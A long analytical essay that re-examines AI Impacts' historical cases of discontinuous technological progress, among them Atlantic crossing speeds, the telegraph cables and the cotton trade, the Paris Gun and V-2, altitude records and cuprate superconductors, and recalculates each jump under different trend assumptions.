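AI Impacts used a linear trend for the ships, starting in 1841. An exponential trend between the same two points has ships improving by about 1.3 percent a year, and on that trend the aeroplane was only 101 years ahead. Put as dates, ships would have reached 106 knots in about 2271 on the linear trend and in 2020 on the exponential one. The starting point matters too:

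| Start of the ship trend | Knots | Linear (years) | Exponential (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493, Columbus | 5.8 | 1,630 | 380 |
| 1838, *Sirius* | 8.0 | 307 | 75 |
| 1841, *Britannia* | 11.0 | 351 | 101 |
| 1863, *Scotia* | 14.5 | 309 | 100 |
| 1884, *Oregon* | 18.6 | 262 | 96 |
| 1900, *Deutschland* | 23.4 | 259 | 107 |

Starting with Columbus adds three and a half centuries of slow sailing ships, which makes any modern advance look larger. When the trend starts with a steamship, the linear results range from 259 to 351 years and the exponential ones from 75 to 107. AI Impacts' starting date gives the largest linear figure of the five. The exponential results are so close to 100 years that small details decide whether the jump counts as large. For example, dividing the 3,040 kilometres by the recorded flight time of 15 hours and 57 minutes gives an average of 103 knots instead of 106,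 which alone reduces the 101 years to 98.

The speeds of later ships help decide between the two curves. The linear trend, extended to 1952, gives a record of 35.5 knots, and the exponential trend gives 44.8. The liner *United States* set the record that year at 35.59 knots. The near-perfect match is partly luck, because liners had run a little below the linear trend in the 1930s and governments subsidised many of the record-breakers. But after 1909 ships never came close to the exponential trend, so a figure of around 300 years is much more believable than one of around 100.

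### Aircraft speed without an ocean

Official airspeed records have no minimum threshold comparable to the width of the Atlantic, and they contain only one substantial discontinuity between 1903 and 1976. It came in March 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* equates this jump to 19 years of progress at the previous rate. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, the Ministry of Supply had commissioned the research aircraft because Britain was far behind in supersonic design.

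Before the Delta 2, the speed record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour each year. AI Impacts gives an average of 129 from then to 1965, but that figure includes the jump itself. Counting from the Delta 2's record, the average is about 103, still more than six times the earlier rate.

Even this jump depends on which aircraft count. AI Impacts used only official records set by crewed aircraft that could take off under their own power. The take-off requirement is another entry condition, and it excluded some of the fastest aircraft, including the American Bell X-1, a rocket plane that another aircraft carried into the air. The X-1 had secretly reached 891 miles per hour in November 1947. If that flight counts, the Delta 2's lead shrinks from 19 years to less than four.

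The two measures also explain the later jumps in the Atlantic record, which came when someone flew a fast enough aircraft over the ocean, years after such speeds had become possible. Concorde crossed in 1973 at 1,191 miles per hour, but a military jet had already flown faster in 1957. The SR-71 crossed in 1974 at about 1,806 miles per hour, a speed that a closely related aircraft had beaten in 1965.

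### When a passenger could buy a ticket

Alcock and Brown made their crossing years before transatlantic air services began. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* dates the first transatlantic passenger flights by airship to the 1930s, and services by seaplane and propeller aircraft to the middle of that decade. Airships were slow, and the loss of the *Hindenburg* in 1937 ended their use on long routes. Regular services by pressurised aircraft such as the Constellation began in 1945. They stopped in Newfoundland and Ireland, and the flight time was about eleven hours.

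Requiring that passengers can buy a ticket is stricter than requiring a single successful flight, so aircraft take longer to qualify, and the model implies that a longer wait should produce a larger jump. Flying from New York to London in eleven hours means averaging roughly 270 knots, compared with the 31 knots that the *Queen Mary* reached in 1938. If the Constellation had been the first alternative to a liner, passengers would have gained more than a thousand years of ship progress at once on a linear trend, or about 200 years on an exponential one. Airships and seaplanes divided that gain into several steps, but only for the people who could get a place on them.

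Passenger jets cut the trip to eight hours in 1958, and aircraft that needed no refuelling stop followed in the 1960s. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, when its cost and fuel consumption ended supersonic service. The Geography of Transport Systems notes that the ordinary flight time has barely changed in more than half a century. The last two jumps in AI Impacts' table fall within that period.

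### A missile that could not be slow

Until the 1950s, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was on a vehicle that could also carry a person. That changed in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the R-7 traveled at about 10,000 knots, a discontinuity equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

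A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone, so its range depends on how fast it is going when the engines stop. On a flat Earth without air, the most efficient launch angle is 45 degrees. A missile with horizontal speed *u* then lands at a distance

$$R = \frac{2u^2}{g}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}},$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For Alcock and Brown's 3,040 kilometres this gives about 7,500 knots. Dodge (2025) defines an intercontinental missile as one that flies more than 5,500 kilometres, which requires about 10,000 knots. The curvature of the Earth reduces these speeds by between a tenth and a fifth, but they remain far above anything an aircraft could do in 1957.

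An aeroplane can be slow and still fly far, as the bomber of 1919 did. An efficiently launched missile's range depends on its speed, and one that flies at half the speed needed to cross the Atlantic falls into the sea a quarter of the way across. Rockets could therefore improve smoothly for decades and still enter the record thousands of knots above the previous best. AI Impacts uses the same physics to check its result. The R-7 would have been less than 100 years ahead of the linear trend only if its horizontal speed had been below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have travelled less than 300 kilometres.

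Grace concludes that someone watching the trends could have forecast the jump. The forecaster could have estimated its approximate height from the width of the ocean and the strength of gravity alone, but would have needed data on rockets to estimate when they would be fast enough. The forecaster would also have had to assume that aircraft wouldn't reach that speed first, which was a fairly safe assumption by the 1950s. For the 1919 crossing, a forecaster would have needed trends for both the range and the speed of aircraft, because the width of the ocean sets no minimum speed for an aeroplane.

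The size of the discontinuity is much less certain in years than in knots. AI Impacts' 500 years comes from a linear trend through two crossings, at 138 knots in 1937 and 288 in 1945, with no data between 1945 and the missile. An exponential trend through the same two points reduces the discontinuity to 28 years. That trend is hard to believe, because it predicts aircraft crossings at over 800 knots by 1957, and a jet airliner crossed at only 486 the following year. But an exponential trend that starts with Alcock and Brown predicts about 470 knots for the airliner's crossing, slightly closer than the linear trend's 520, and it puts the R-7 about 80 years ahead. The discontinuity is substantial on all three trends, but whether it is large depends on which one is used.

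These figures also include only flight time. By Grace's rough calculation, the missile cut the Moscow to New York trip from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. New Space Economy (2026) reports that preparing an R-7 for launch took up to 20 hours, so an unprepared missile could reach New York later than a bomber that took off when the order came.

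## The Atlantic telegraph: speed of a short message against capacity, price and trade

The electric telegraph, like the aeroplane later, worked over land years before it crossed the Atlantic. By 1850 the United States had 12,000 miles of telegraph wire, according to PBS's *How the Early Cable Was Used*, but a message to Europe still travelled at the speed of a ship. In August 1858 the Atlantic Telegraph Company completed a cable between Ireland and Newfoundland, but it failed within weeks. A lasting cable followed in July 1866. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts both as discontinuities, of 2,085 years for the 1858 cable and 1,335 years for the 1866 cable.

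These figures are for a message of 140 characters, a length that AI Impacts chose "somewhat arbitrarily". A ship carries a long message as fast as a short one, but a telegraph operator sends one letter at a time, so a message twice as long takes twice as long to arrive.

### The Queen's ninety-nine words

In August 1858 Queen Victoria sent President Buchanan a greeting of 99 words, which famously took 16½ hours, or ten minutes a word. At that rate 140 characters, or about 25 words, would take 4.2 hours. The cable was about 2,000 nautical miles long, so the message would travel at 480 knots. The fastest ships made about 14 knots and were gaining 0.221 knots a year on the linear trend. The cable's lead over them is then

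$$\frac{480 - 14}{0.221} \approx 2{,}100 \text{ years.}$$

This is close enough to 2,085 years that AI Impacts probably used the Queen's message too. An exponential trend for the ships would reduce the lead to about 280 years. A longer message also reduces the lead. On the linear trend, the cable was about a thousand years ahead for a 50-word message and about 45 years ahead for a 500-word message.

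The 16½ hours are misleading. While the message was going through, the company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, defied the directors' orders and had a crew lift the cable to look for a fault he suspected near the Irish shore. *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson and the First Atlantic Cable*, a history of the project, concludes that the sending time was far shorter. Colonist's *The Atlantic Telegraph* reprints a letter in which the company's secretary, George Saward, put it at 67 minutes. Saward had an interest in making the cable look good, but his figure works out at 1.5 words a minute, which is believable. An outside electrician who watched tests before the laying put the rate at about one word a minute, though Whitehouse claimed four.

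By Saward's timing, the 1858 cable carried 25 words across the Atlantic in 17 minutes, or at about 7,100 knots. At that speed, the cable was 32,000 years ahead of the linear trend for ships.

The figure for the 1866 cable depends on the same message, because the past trend by then included the 1858 cable. Speed rose from 11 knots in 1841 to 480 in 1858, a gain of 27.6 knots a year and more than a hundred times the pace of the ships. Operators on the 1866 cable sent about eight words a minute at first, so 25 words took three minutes and travelled at about 38,400 knots. That is about 1,370 years ahead of the steeper trend, again close to AI Impacts' result.

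But if the 1858 cable reached 7,100 knots, the trend before 1866 rises by 417 knots a year, and the 1866 cable was only 67 years ahead of it. Changing the timing of one message turns jumps of 2,085 and 1,335 years into jumps of about 32,000 and 67. If the 1858 cable is left out because it soon failed, the 1866 cable is about 170,000 years ahead of the linear trend for ships and 620 years ahead of the exponential one. AI Impacts warns that it did not thoroughly vet its data for this case. Under all these assumptions, a short message suddenly crossed much faster, but the number of years means very little.

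### When a ship was faster

If a cable carries *c* words an hour and a ship takes *H* hours, the ship wins for any message longer than

$$W = c \times H.$$

*Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) puts the usual steamship crossing at around ten days, or 240 hours. At six words an hour, the rate usually quoted for the Queen's message, a cable working day and night would have sent 1,440 words in that time. A longer text, such as a long newspaper article, would have arrived sooner by ship.

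Other timings are very different. The historian Gillian Cookson writes in *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable* that Buchanan's 143-word reply took ten hours. The economics blog Conversable Economist attributes part of the delay on the 1858 cable to weak signals, which operators had to confirm and repeat.

| Cable and timing | Words an hour | Time for 25 words | Break-even length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
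| 1858, Queen's message in 16½ hours | 6 | 4.2 hours | 1,440 |
| 1858, Buchanan's reply in 10 hours | 14 | 1.7 hours | 3,400 |
| 1858, Queen's message in 67 minutes | 89 | 17 minutes | 21,000 |
| 1866, eight words a minute | 480 | 3 minutes | 115,000 |

Cookson estimates that without the cable, a message took perhaps twelve days by fast steamer and inland telegraph. That figure would raise every break-even length, the length at which a message takes as long by cable as by ship, by a fifth. By 1866, a message had to be as long as a novel to arrive sooner by ship.

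By the same calculation, the 1866 cable could send at most 115,000 words, or about 380 letters of 300 words each, if it worked continuously for the ten days a ship took to cross. A single mail steamer carried far more, so the telegraph was no advance for someone who wanted to send a large volume of writing across the Atlantic.

### Capacity without a jump

Later cables greatly increased the amount of information that could cross the Atlantic, but *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) finds no clear discontinuities in this capacity. Since January 2023, the paper has carried a notice that it contains uncorrected errors. According to the notice, these probably don't affect the overall conclusion, but the individual numbers deserve some caution.

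The main measure is the bandwidth-distance product, which multiplies the bits a line carries per second by the distance they travel before the signal needs renewing. Engineers use it because they can often trade one for the other. AI Impacts read the values for 1840 to 2015 off a published graph. If the product had been growing exponentially, optical fibre, which carries signals as light, arrived 27 years early, and the next two or three developments may also have been substantial discontinuities. If the logarithm of the product was itself growing exponentially, there are no jumps of more than ten years. The two assumptions for the product *m* at time *t* are

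$$\ln m = a + gt \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln m = A e^{kt}.$$

The left-hand formula is the ordinary exponential trend. In the right-hand formula, the yearly percentage gain keeps rising, so a large step late in the series can still fit the trend. AI Impacts prefers this accelerating curve because it fits the whole series well. But the series includes fibre and everything after it, and a forecaster in 1970 would have had much less reason to choose that curve.

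Comparing fibre directly with its predecessor is more convincing than relying on the graph, which shows only broad types of system and leaves out many smaller improvements. In 1975 the best coaxial cable, a shielded copper line, carried 274 megabits per second and needed a repeater to renew the signal about every kilometre. The first commercial fibre system carried only 45 megabits per second, but its repeaters could be ten kilometres apart. Its speed multiplied by its repeater spacing was therefore about 1.6 times as high, equal to less than five years of progress at the 11 percent a year that AI Impacts estimates for the period. AI Impacts allows for a factor of two, or about six years. Both figures are well below the 27 years that the graph suggests, and neither requires an accelerating trend.

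AI Impacts also finds no jump of more than ten years within fibre optics between 1975 and 2000, or in the bandwidth of Atlantic cables between 1956 and 2018, including during the change from copper to fibre. Growth in Atlantic bandwidth sped up between 1996 and 2001 and then stagnated for about fifteen years, which AI Impacts tentatively attributes to heavy investment during the dot-com bubble. The Atlantic series begins ninety years after the first lasting cable, so it can't show whether the telegraph itself was a jump in capacity.

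Fibre was a small step backwards in signal speed. Light in a fibre travels at roughly 70 percent of its speed in a vacuum, while electrical signals in a good copper cable travel at about 80 percent of that speed. A signal takes about 18 milliseconds to cover 2,000 nautical miles in fibre and about 15 in copper.

### A hundred dollars a message

Few people could afford to use the 1866 cable. Scientific American's editors complained in August 1866 that a message of exactly twenty words had cost them £24, or $120 in gold, when the published price was £20 (*Cost to Message London Is “Exorbitant”*). PBS gives the initial rate as $10 a word with a minimum of ten words. Both sources put the minimum charge at about $100, but they differ on how many words it bought. PBS equates the sum with ten weeks' pay for a skilled workman.

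At these prices the cable was idle most of the time. It carried 2,772 commercial messages in three months of 1867, or about 30 a day, which PBS puts at 5 percent of its capacity. The company then halved the price to $46.80 for ten words. Daily revenue rose from $2,500 to $2,800, so traffic must have more than doubled. Even at the lower price, ten words cost a skilled workman nearly five weeks' pay. Rates began to fall further after a French company laid a competing cable in 1869. By 1900 there were fifteen cables across the Atlantic.

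Businesses sent about 90 percent of the early traffic. They saved money with codebooks in which one word stood for a whole phrase. For one fireworks manufacturer, "festival" meant a case of three mammoth torpedoes. Governments and newspapers also used the cable when the news was important enough to justify the expense. In 1858 the British government used the first cable to cancel orders for two regiments in Canada to sail home, which officials estimated saved £50,000 to £60,000. In 1870 the editor of the *New York Tribune* spent $5,000 on a single report about the Franco-Prussian War.

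### What the cable did to the cotton trade

Steinwender measured the cable's effect on one large group of business users, the merchants who bought cotton in New York and sold it in Liverpool. Cotton made up more than half of American exports in the mid-1800s. She collected daily prices, shipments and freight costs from newspapers for 604 working days, from a year before the 1866 cable opened to a year after. The newspapers also reported the date of the latest foreign prices, so she could tell how old the merchants' information was each day.

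| Average | Before the cable | After the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Liverpool news in New York (working days) | 10.03 | 1.31 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price (pence per pound) | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Daily exports, New York to Liverpool (bales) | 460 | 632 |

News still took a day or so because telegraph stations on land had to pass each message along. Ships would have had to travel 7.7 times as fast to reduce the delay as much, which is about 440 years of progress on the linear trend or 160 on the exponential one. In *The Atlantic Telegraph Cable and Capital Market Information Flows*, Hoag (2006) found some evidence that the lag between the New York and London prices of a security traded in both cities fell from ten days to zero.

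Old news cost cotton merchants money. At the end of September 1865 the Liverpool price rose 12 percent in two days, but the news reached New York only on 9 October, when the price there jumped and exports increased. With the cable in place, price gaps between the two cities closed much sooner. The average price difference fell by 35 percent and its variance by 93 percent. Average exports rose by 37 percent and their variance by 114 percent, as merchants adjusted their shipments to current demand.

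Something else may have changed at the same time, since the American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin. Cotton prices were falling, and the average gap shrank only from 16 to 14 percent of the New York price. Steinwender prefers to measure the gap in pence because merchants paid most transport costs by weight, and she reports that the results also hold for logarithms of prices. The fall of 0.91 pence remains when she subtracts transport costs, adjusts for cotton supplies and leaves out four weeks when exporting was unprofitable. The rise in average exports is less certain. Without those four weeks and with no other adjustments, it is about 25 percent and could plausibly be due to chance, though it becomes larger and clearer when she allows for transport costs.

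The best evidence that information was responsible comes from day-to-day variation. Before the cable, New York prices followed the latest Liverpool price to arrive by ship and did not respond to the previous day's Liverpool price, which nobody in New York could have known. After the cable opened, they followed the telegraphed price instead. Delays also varied within each period because bad weather slowed some ships and the cable occasionally broke down. Across the whole two years, each extra day of delay was associated with about 23 percent more variance in the price difference. Within the periods before and after the cable, the estimated increase was smaller and less certain.

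Steinwender estimates the total gain at 8 percent of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of it came from sending cotton at better times and the rest from more trade. Newspapers did not report daily cotton prices before the Civil War, so there is no earlier trend to use in converting this gain into years of progress. But the gain was far smaller than the change in message speed, since the cotton still crossed by ship.

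Some merchants benefited from telegrams without paying for them. The cotton exchanges had newsrooms where merchants could read the latest foreign prices for free, so one expensive message could serve a whole market. For these merchants, as for bankers, governments and large newspapers, news suddenly began to arrive faster in 1866. A family with relatives across the ocean had little use for a shared price report and could not afford its own telegram, so it still relied on letters, which took about ten days.

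## The Paris Gun and the V-2: records in height and range, little military effect

Weapon designers can break a record on one property by giving up others, much as the early Atlantic cables beat ships only for short messages. Two German weapons set altitude records but did little for Germany's war effort. In 1918 the arms maker Krupp built the Paris Gun, whose shells rose 42.3 kilometres into the air. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) counts this as a discontinuity of 227 years. In 1942 the German army's V-2, a rocket that became the first ballistic missile used in war, reached 85 kilometres in a test, which AI Impacts counts as another discontinuity, of 120 years.

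### Trading weight for range

A gun can give its shell only a limited amount of energy. Without air resistance, a shell of mass *m* that leaves the barrel with energy *E* can travel at most

$$R = \frac{2E}{mg},$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the same energy, a shell half as heavy can go twice as far.

Krupp built the Paris Gun from large naval guns. One of them, the Long Max, fired a 743-kilogram shell 28 kilometres. Krupp fitted longer, narrower barrels inside such guns and fired a 106-kilogram shell 120 kilometres, according to *Avoiding the Paris Gun Trap* (Grundhauser, 2020). Grundhauser's thesis, written at a US Army college, relies on the papers of Krupp's designer, Fritz Rausenberger, and on a technical history by Gerald Bull and Charles Murphy.

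According to the formula, the Long Max gave its shell at least 102 million joules of energy. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Porter, 2021) puts the speed of the Paris Gun's shell at 1,610 metres per second, which gives it 137 million joules. The energy therefore rose by a third at most, while the range more than quadrupled. Krupp got most of the extra distance by firing a shell one-seventh as heavy.

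The Paris Gun's height record was a by-product of its range. General Ludendorff wanted the guns to reach 120 kilometres so that they could still hit Paris after a planned German withdrawal. A shell fired at 55 degrees that travels 120 kilometres on a parabola rises about 43 kilometres.

The shell carried only about 7 kilograms of explosive because, Rausenberger explained, the violent acceleration in the barrel limited how much it could hold. The only suitable target was the fortified area of Paris, about 20 kilometres across. He expected that such a small shell "could only have a psychological effect on the enemy", and that even this would take weeks or months of continuous firing.

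### Five months of shelling

The bombardment lasted from 23 March to 9 August 1918, with firing on 43 days. It killed 256 people and wounded 620. One shell caused a third of the deaths, killing 88 people when it brought down part of the church of St Gervais on a Good Friday congregation. Grundhauser added up the daily figures and got 352 shells, one more than many histories give. Each shell held 7 kilograms of explosive, so together they held about 2.5 tonnes, less than half the weight of bombs that an average B-29 carried over Japan in March 1945.

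The guns wore out quickly and scattered their shells. According to Porter, each barrel came with 60 numbered shells of increasing diameter, because every shot widened the bore. Crews had to fire them in order, and one gun blew up when its crew did not. *Paris Gun*, an entry on a spaceflight history site, gives a barrel life of 65 shots. Porter also reports that only 183 of almost 370 shells landed inside the city, so his total includes shells that the count of 352 leaves out.

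Henry Miller, an American artillery officer who visited Paris four times during the bombardment, thought that two shells would land within a kilometre of each other only by chance. People near an explosion seemed startled rather than frightened, and some hurried over to see the damage. Grundhauser reports that Miller doubted the gun was nearly as effective as bombers costing the same amount. Some American officers disagreed, pointing to the disruption of government business in Paris, and expected long-range guns to be useful against other special targets.

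### The V-2's payload and its victims

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having another Paris Gun, and the German army turned to rockets as a replacement. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Karl Becker, an artillery expert who had worked on the Paris Gun, was the rocket programme's main early promoter. He believed that the surprise appearance of a radically new weapon could stun an enemy, and probably thought the gun had failed because it wasn't revolutionary enough.

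The V-2 outranged the Paris Gun without sacrificing payload as the gun had. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) describes a rocket of more than 13 tons with a warhead of one metric ton and a range of about 210 miles. The V-2 therefore had nearly three times the range of the Paris Gun and carried over a hundred times as much explosive. But the army gave up the ability to reuse the weapon, as it could a gun or a bomber, because every V-2 destroyed its own engine, pumps and gyroscopes on impact.

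The V-2 was also inaccurate. Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"*, writes that crews could aim it only at a large urban area, and that many rockets failed in flight or exploded in the countryside. He estimates that Germany launched about 3,000, nearly all at London and Antwerp. Even if every one had arrived, they would have delivered 3,000 tonnes of warheads in seven months, while the B-29s dropped half that weight on Tokyo in one night.

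About a thousand V-2s landed in the London area, killing about 2,700 people and seriously injuring 6,500. That is nearly three deaths per rocket, compared with 0.7 per shell for the Paris Gun.

Many of the people who built the rocket also died. The main factory was in tunnels near Nordhausen, where about 6,000 slave labourers worked on the V-2 and the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that Germany also used against London. They came from a concentration camp of about 20,000 people, where the US Strategic Bombing Survey found intolerable conditions and a high death rate. Weapons and Warfare's *The move to Poland* estimates that 20,000 people died there during the war, more than seven times as many as the V-2 killed in London. The comparison is rough, because the prisoners also made V-1s and the V-2 also killed people in Antwerp.

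### Rockets against bombers

A bomber costs more than a rocket but can fly again. If a bomber costs $C_b$ and carries a load $L$, and a rocket costs $C_r$ and carries a warhead $w$, the bomber delivers more for the money once it has survived

$$n = \frac{C_b}{C_r} \times \frac{w}{L}$$

sorties. The head of the Nordhausen factory estimated that the ten-thousandth V-2 would cost 56,000 Reichsmarks, or about $22,400 at the official pre-war exchange rate. A B-29 cost $620,000, as much as 28 rockets, and carried an average of 5.3 tonnes in the raids of March 1945. It therefore matched the V-2 after about five sorties. In those raids the Americans lost one aircraft in 72 sorties, so each tonne of bombs cost about $1,600 in lost aircraft, one-fourteenth of what a V-2 cost to deliver the same weight.

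Other American heavy bombers cost less and carried less. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* reports that the army bought 34,625 heavy bombers for $9.2 billion, or about $266,000 each. At that price, a bomber with a fifth of the B-29's load would match the V-2 after 11 sorties.

These figures leave out crews, fuel and bases for the bombers, and launch crews and fuel for the rockets. German bombers would also have faced much stronger defences over Britain than the B-29s met over Japan. But the price given for the rocket is too low. Germany built between 6,000 and 7,000 V-2s, so it never reached the ten-thousandth, which would have taken an estimated 3,500 hours of labour. The thousandth took more than twice as long. Neufeld also judges that the Allies' four-engined bombers were far more effective.

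Weapons and Warfare cites a Survey estimate that producing the V-1 and V-2 in 1944 and 1945 cost Germany as much as 24,000 fighters, at a time when it was building 36,000 aircraft a year.

### A weapon nobody could shoot down

The best argument for the V-2 is that no defence could stop it after launch. Comparing it with the V-1 shows roughly how much that advantage was worth. The V-1 had a warhead of about the same weight, but it flew slowly enough for fighters and anti-aircraft guns to intercept. British defences destroyed about 55 percent of the V-1s approaching England, so Germany had to send a little over two for each one that got through.

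A V-1 took about 800 hours of labour to build without its warhead, or about 1,800 hours for each one that got past the defences. Even the cheapest V-2 that the factory's director could foresee would have taken nearly twice those 1,800 hours. A V-2 took between four and nine times as much labour as a V-1, and Neufeld puts its full cost at ten times or more. Avoiding the defences offset only about a factor of two of that difference. He adds that the V-2's invulnerability helped the Allies in one respect, because they diverted fewer resources to defending against it.

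The US Strategic Bombing Survey concedes that the outcome for London might have been very different if the rockets had come a year earlier and in ten times the numbers. But Germany would have struggled to fuel that many. Hitler wanted to open the campaign with 5,000 rockets, and the factory's director considered even that impractical because there was too little propellant.

The V-2's importance after the war is much clearer. Its successors include the R-7 missile and the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon. Neufeld argues that Germany's new weapons came too early, because the missiles had neither accurate guidance nor nuclear warheads. An atomic bomb destroyed about three square miles, so a missile carrying one could miss by most of a mile and still destroy its target. The V-2 could not have lifted the Fat Man atomic bomb, which weighed nearly five times as much as the V-2's own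 warhead.

### Six jumps for objects

AI Impacts counts anything that people have sent upward, including stones, kites and debris, and measures height from the launch site. It finds six discontinuities of more than ten years:

| Year | Object | Height (km) | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Balloon | 4.0 | 1,032 |
| 1803 | Balloon | 7.3 | 1,693 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun shell | 42.3 | 227 |
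| 1942 | V-2 | 85 | 120 |
| 1944 | V-2 | 174.6 | 11 |
| 1957 | Pellets | 864,000 | 35 |

The trend before the balloons depends on rough guesses, including a height of 2.5 kilometres for debris from a gunpowder explosion in 1280. The 1957 record involved the most extreme trade-off in the table. Explosive charges on a rocket shot pellets about a centimetre across into orbit around the Sun. To achieve this, the designers gave up instruments, radio and any way of checking where the pellets went.

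The 1944 record may not have required a better rocket. Without air resistance, a projectile fired straight up rises twice as high as the same projectile fired for maximum range. The launch crew gave up range by firing the record rocket vertically, and it reached 174.6 kilometres, just over twice the 85 kilometres reached in 1942.

The size of the V-2's larger jump depends on the assumed trend. With a straight line from a balloon at 2.7 kilometres in December 1783 to the Paris Gun, the jump equals 120 years of progress at the earlier rate, the same as AI Impacts' figure. With an exponential curve through the same two points, it equals nine and a half years, just too few to count as substantial.

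### The record before the Paris Gun

Grace's summary of the project gives the height record before the Paris Gun as about one mile. This must be a mistake, since the project's altitude page lists a balloon reaching 7,280 metres, or four and a half miles, in 1803. The error doesn't seem to have affected the calculation, because a jump of 227 years on a linear trend from the early balloons implies a previous record of between 15 and 19 kilometres.

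That is probably still too low. By 1914 meteorologists were sending up small unmanned balloons with recording instruments. *Explorers of the Air*, a newspaper item from that year, reports that one from the University of Pavia in Italy had reached 121,000 feet, or 36.9 kilometres. If so, the Paris Gun beat the record by only 5.4 kilometres. Its lead over a linear trend from 1783 then falls from 227 years to about 16, and its lead over an exponential trend falls to about three years. *Paris Gun* gives the shell's height as 40 kilometres instead of 42.3, which would reduce the linear figure to less than ten years.

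A newspaper is a weak source for a scientific record, and heights measured in such thin air are easy to get wrong. NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, has a photograph of the launch of balloons that reached 23,870 metres in July 1913. If that was the previous record, the gun was about 108 years ahead of a linear trend and 29 years ahead of an exponential one.

AI Impacts recognised that it might have missed steady progress between 1893 and 1918, but thought this was fairly unlikely to remove the jump. Its *Cases of discontinuous technological progress* includes the Paris Gun among the large, robust discontinuities, but the gun doesn't belong there if the Pavia measurement is right.

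### One jump for people

Requiring a living passenger removes the Paris Gun, the V-2 and the pellets from the list. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) also measures from sea level, so mountaineers count. The 1803 balloon is then compared with Inca climbers, who reached 6,739 metres in about 1500, and AI Impacts considers the earlier trend too uncertain to calculate a jump.

The altitude record for people rose much more slowly than the record for shells and rockets. In early 1961 the human record was 51 kilometres, only slightly above the Paris Gun's. The American X-15 rocket plane had set that record two weeks before Yuri Gagarin reached 327 kilometres in a Soviet spacecraft that April. Gagarin's flight is the only discontinuity of more than ten years in the series of human altitude records, at 23 years.

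That figure assumes exponential growth across all the rocket planes since 1951. The X-15 was improving faster than its predecessors, and Gagarin was only five years ahead of the trend set by its latest flights. AI Impacts prefers the 23-year figure because the X-15 had set just two records by then. A linear trend through the rocket planes would put him about a century ahead, because the planes had raised the record by less than three kilometres a year.

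In December 1968 Apollo 8 carried three astronauts around the Moon, 377,000 kilometres from Earth. The previous record was 1,369 kilometres. AI Impacts counts this 275-fold increase as a jump of only five years' progress, because the records rose so steeply from 1964 to 1966. If the trend starts with Gagarin's flight instead, the jump is 19 years.

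## Cuprate superconductors: a jump in critical temperature, decades before wide use

The Paris Gun set its altitude record as a by-product of its long range. Physicists, by contrast, had been trying to raise the critical temperature of superconductors for more than seventy years when it jumped in 1987. The new materials took over thirty years to reach large-scale use because they lacked several other properties that magnets and power cables need.

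An ordinary wire resists an electric current and turns part of the current's energy into heat. In a superconductor, the resistance drops abruptly to zero below a certain temperature, called the critical temperature, and a current can then flow indefinitely with no power supply. Mercury, the first known superconductor, has a critical temperature of 4.2 kelvin (K), or about −269 °C. Keeping anything that cold usually takes liquid helium, which is expensive. Liquid nitrogen is a common industrial coolant, but it boils at 77 K, and before 1987 no known material superconducted at that temperature.

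### From 35 K to 93 K in a year

The record critical temperature rose from 4.2 K in 1911, for mercury, to 23.2 K in 1974, according to *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026). In 1986 a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen reached 35 K. The following year a similar ceramic with yttrium, known as YBCO, reached 93 K. Both are cuprates, compounds built around flat layers of copper and oxygen atoms.

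AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives a past rate of 0.41 K a year, which is the slope of a straight line from mercury to the 1986 cuprate. The size of the 1987 jump is then

$$D = \frac{93 - 35}{0.41} - 1 \approx 140 \text{ years.}$$

At the old rate, the record would have reached 93 K in about 2127. The series contains three smaller jumps as well:

| Year | Material | Critical temperature (K) | Discontinuity (years) |
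|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 | 14 |
| 1986 | Lanthanum cuprate | 35 | 26 |
| 1987 | Yttrium cuprate (YBCO) | 93 | 140 |
| 1987 | Bismuth cuprate | 105 | 10 |

The last of these barely qualifies. Its gain of 12 K equals about ten years of progress at the average rate from 1911 to 1987, which was 1.17 K a year including YBCO's jump, but only about two years at the faster rate that AI Impacts gives for the years after 1986.

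A straight line fits the earlier trend better than an exponential curve because progress was slowing. The record critical temperature rose by 0.39 K a year up to 1941 and by only 0.22 K a year from then until 1974. With an exponential trend, YBCO's lead would be about 34 years instead of 140.

The result depends more on how the 1986 lanthanum cuprate is counted. Grace puts its critical temperature at around 30 K, which increases YBCO's lead to about 180 years. If nobody had found it first, YBCO would have been nearly 220 years ahead of the trend up to 1974. Grace wondered why people found the least surprising cuprate first. She guessed that there were many unsurprising ones, and that a substance becomes famous only if people discover it before a more exciting one.

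### The ceiling near 30 K

Grace regards the 1986 discovery as surprising mainly for theoretical reasons. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer had explained superconductivity with what is now called BCS theory. An electron moving through a metal pulls the positively charged atoms slightly towards it, and the extra positive charge attracts a second electron. This weak attraction binds electrons into pairs, which flow without resistance until heat breaks them up. In its simplest form the theory gives a critical temperature of

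$$T_c \approx 1.13\,\Theta\,e^{-1/\lambda},$$

where Θ measures how fast the atoms can vibrate, expressed as a temperature, and λ is the strength of the attraction. With Θ at 300 K, a typical value for a metal, and λ at 0.4, the formula gives 28 K. Physicists expected a much stronger attraction to make the crystal unstable, so a limit of about 30 K seemed reasonable, and the slow progress since 1911 appeared to confirm it.

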